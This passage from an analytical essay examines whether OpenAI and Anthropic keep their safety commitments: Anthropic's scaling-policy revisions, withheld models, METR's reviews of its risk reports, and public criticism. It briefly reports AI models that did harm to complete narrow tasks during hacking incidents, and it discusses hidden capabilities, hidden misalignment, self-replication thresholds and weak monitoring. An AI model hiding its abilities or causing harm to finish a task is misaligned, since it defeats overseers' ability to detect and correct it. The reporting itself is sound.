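The condition no longer looks far-fetched. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and presented it as the more safety-minded company, and both companies now think AI may soon automate AI research. Yet Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in September 2026 they were still "locked in steep competition" and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It could argue that no rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough to deserve its help. Because the promise leaves so much to OpenAI's own judgement, nobody can prove that the company broke it, and it gives outsiders little protection.

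### How Anthropic planned to stop itself

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) made a more precise commitment. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stronger safeguards. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

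The company planned to test a model whenever its effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a third below the danger level.

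Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, Anthropic might loosen its limits after consulting governments.

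The company did not follow every detail. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses created minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

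Each change may have been sensible. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy with its board's approval, so the promise to pause could last only as long as its leaders wanted to keep it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Its replacement eleven months later, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

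The table compares the two policies in the case where Anthropic has a very capable model and cannot yet show that it is safe.

| Anthropic's position | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every rival | pause | delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Level with rivals who can all show that their models are safe | pause | delay until its precautions match theirs |
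| Level with a careless rival | pause, except in an extreme emergency | no promise to delay |

Anthropic now promises to slow down when it has a lead, but it doesn't promise to drop out of the race. The promise in the first row may rarely apply, since it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The last row is the most important because it describes the kind of race that careful builders say they fear.

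The company also changed its position on competitors, and may now justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also say when it thinks its own models pose a significant risk, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

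Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, which "could result in a world that is less safe". This is the duty-to-build argument, which the company had refused in 2023 to let override the policy except in an emergency. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

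In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds some practical reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Governments had also become more interested in economic growth than in safety, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, describes security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

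Ambiguous tests call for better tests and for caution, which Anthropic had shown by adding safeguards in doubtful cases. The impossible safeguards are a more revealing reason for changing the policy. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not protect a dangerous model. It saw that this rule might soon force it to stop, and changed the rule first. It did so openly, rejecting the less honest option of keeping the promise but defining the higher levels so loosely that any company could meet them. But because it made the change before reaching those levels, nobody can know whether it would have stopped.

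In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He also asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is. A commitment made in advance is more useful, because the decision to pause may come when a rival is catching up, investors are impatient and the evidence of danger is uncertain. A company that has made no commitment can easily persuade itself to wait for clearer evidence.

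### Delayed releases and lost revenue

Careful builders can point to several times when a company held back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for almost nine months, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text. The delay cost OpenAI little because it had no product to sell.

Anthropic gave up much more in 2022. TIME later reported that the company had a version of Claude ready that summer but did not release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and became the best-known AI company in the world, while Claude came out the following March. Anthropic's delay is probably the best example of a careful builder holding back to its own disadvantage. It also supports the careful builders' claim that somebody else will go ahead, because it delayed the race by a few months at most.

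In October 2026 Amodei gave a longer list of things Anthropic had done over the previous year that, he said, made AI safer and cost the company money. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had questioned what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act.

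Amodei's first example is Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. The sacrifice was political rather than financial, since Scott Alexander estimates that such laws cost AI companies very little. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

He also cites the strict filters that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. These can also block legitimate scientists, which presumably loses the company some customers. But the filters were less dependable than they appear in his list. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second report on its models' risks, notes that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters. The company disclosed the gap itself and revised its earlier assessment of the danger.

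Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies, a policy that Amodei has said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. This is a real sacrifice, though the ban also makes distillation harder for Chinese competitors. The company has also clashed with the Department of War after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal shows that Anthropic will defy a powerful customer on principle, but it had nothing to do with the speed of AI development. Neither did the company's recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

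Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is more relevant. The company probably lost sales, although it gained a good deal of publicity. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes a model that Anthropic has kept for internal use and calls only "Model 2". He suggests that it may be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

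Withholding a model helps keep it from criminals but does much less to prevent loss of control. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own use. The halt camp worries mainly about what happens inside the company, where delaying a release may change nothing.

None of these examples required Anthropic to let a rival overtake it. Its decision in November to postpone training its next model comes closer, because it affects how fast the company develops AI. But Anthropic was at the front of the field at the time, so it gave up only part of its lead, which its policy still allows. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer drop out of the race for safety reasons.

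### What the outside evaluators found

Anthropic might reply that it hasn't needed to stop because its models aren't yet dangerous enough. In August it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It argued that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. If they did, it said, its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

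METR checked this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

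This is only partly reassuring. If the models are safe because they are weak, the protection disappears as they improve, and Anthropic will need either much better safeguards or the willingness to stop.

A second review covered automated AI research, the ability that could make models improve most quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed such thresholds. By August, its best tests in this area had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models.

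Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is too small, is not meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Karpf adds that evaluators who work alongside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there, and compares the arrangement to the one at the energy company Enron, whose auditors failed to expose its fraud. METR, then called ARC Evals, also gave Anthropic substantial advice on the 2023 version of the policy it now helps to check.

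The October review supports some of these worries. It was fairly brief, METR based it only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. For the November review, METR received far more private data and won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Both reviews contain criticisms that the company would presumably have preferred to keep private, which is good evidence that METR was candid in them. Neither review gave METR any power to stop a training run.

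### A resignation and a public rebuke

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September, thought the companies should already have stopped. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, because both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views within days, about 28 times as many as a safety researcher's earlier resignation from OpenAI received. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

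Anthropic did not immediately comment, but two of its employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published his plan to slow AI development while continuing to build. Coxon's account is good evidence of what people at the company believe but weaker evidence that Anthropic is reckless, since a colleague could share his fear and still think leaving would make matters worse.

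On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the fact that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark were among those who signed, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

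Amodei had already answered similar charges in his reply to Calvin. Calvin had pointed out that Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made $500 billion in computing deals, and was spending heavily to speed up AI research, where Claude now "leads" 26% of development tasks. Amodei called all this ordinary business and said it predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

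The answer about ordinary business does not address the objection that a frontier developer's ordinary business is dangerous. The dates would help his case only if Anthropic had since changed course. Its 14-day waiting period is a very small change compared with commitments worth $500 billion.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some things better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed the summer's hacking incidents on a badly configured test, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later abandoned that position, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Another was its comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".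 If the company believed this, it could never let a rival overtake it, whatever its tests showed. Amodei's own view is more moderate, since he accepts that a company behind the leader keeps some influence.

Some of the disagreement is about which standard to apply to Anthropic. Amodei compares it with other AI companies, while the signatories ask whether it is safe. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", and METR's findings fit that description well.

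### Whether the warnings are good for business

Alexander has more evidence that the companies' warnings are not just a marketing ploy or a bid for favourable rules. He cites Amodei's discussion of the danger in 2013 and a podcast from 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI. On the podcast, Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking how to raise more money and "How do we win?"

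People have also risked money to issue the same warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, a risk that a marketing campaign would not explain.

Karpf makes a different charge, which this evidence doesn't rebut. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". When Amodei warned that AI could escape human control, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and reportedly telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. He also argues that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt the tests and audits it already has.

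A proposal can help both the public and the company that makes it. If Anthropic's tests are good, its rivals ought to adopt them. Amodei has been worried since 2013, but that is weak evidence of what he will do when safety conflicts with the success of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The February revision is better evidence, and it supports Karpf. The sales Anthropic has given up support Amodei, although the company has kept its place at the front.

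A sincere founder may even find it harder to stop than a cynical one. If Amodei believes humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead, almost anything that keeps it there, including a stock-market listing, can look to him like a safety measure. Outsiders can't distinguish this belief from ambition until the company has to choose between safety and its lead.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

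Even a complete record of Anthropic's conduct would not show whether founding the company made the world safer. In the formula for when joining the race lowers the risk, a company's restraint affects C, the risk if a careful company leads, but reveals little about d, the danger the company adds by making others hurry. A company could do more harm than good by speeding up its rivals, even if it kept every promise. A broken promise would not settle the question either, because the company could still be much better than whoever would have taken its place.

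Anthropic's best evidence that it influences others for the better is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023, which fits the idea of a race to the top. California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such policies. But Anthropic says it designed its policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were already developing, and of proposals from the British, European and American governments. Its rivals might have adopted something similar without its example, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

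The critics have the same difficulty. They can show that Anthropic builds powerful models, spends heavily on computing and uses Claude to speed up its research, but not how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The release of ChatGPT did more than any other event to start the present race, and it came before Anthropic had a public product. Since then Anthropic has often been in the lead, so its rivals have probably hurried to catch up, but they have also been racing each other.

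It is also unclear what influence the February revision had. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Google DeepMind may have found this easier to say because Anthropic, the company best known for promising to pause, was saying it too. Or the two companies may have reached the same conclusion independently because they were under the same pressure.
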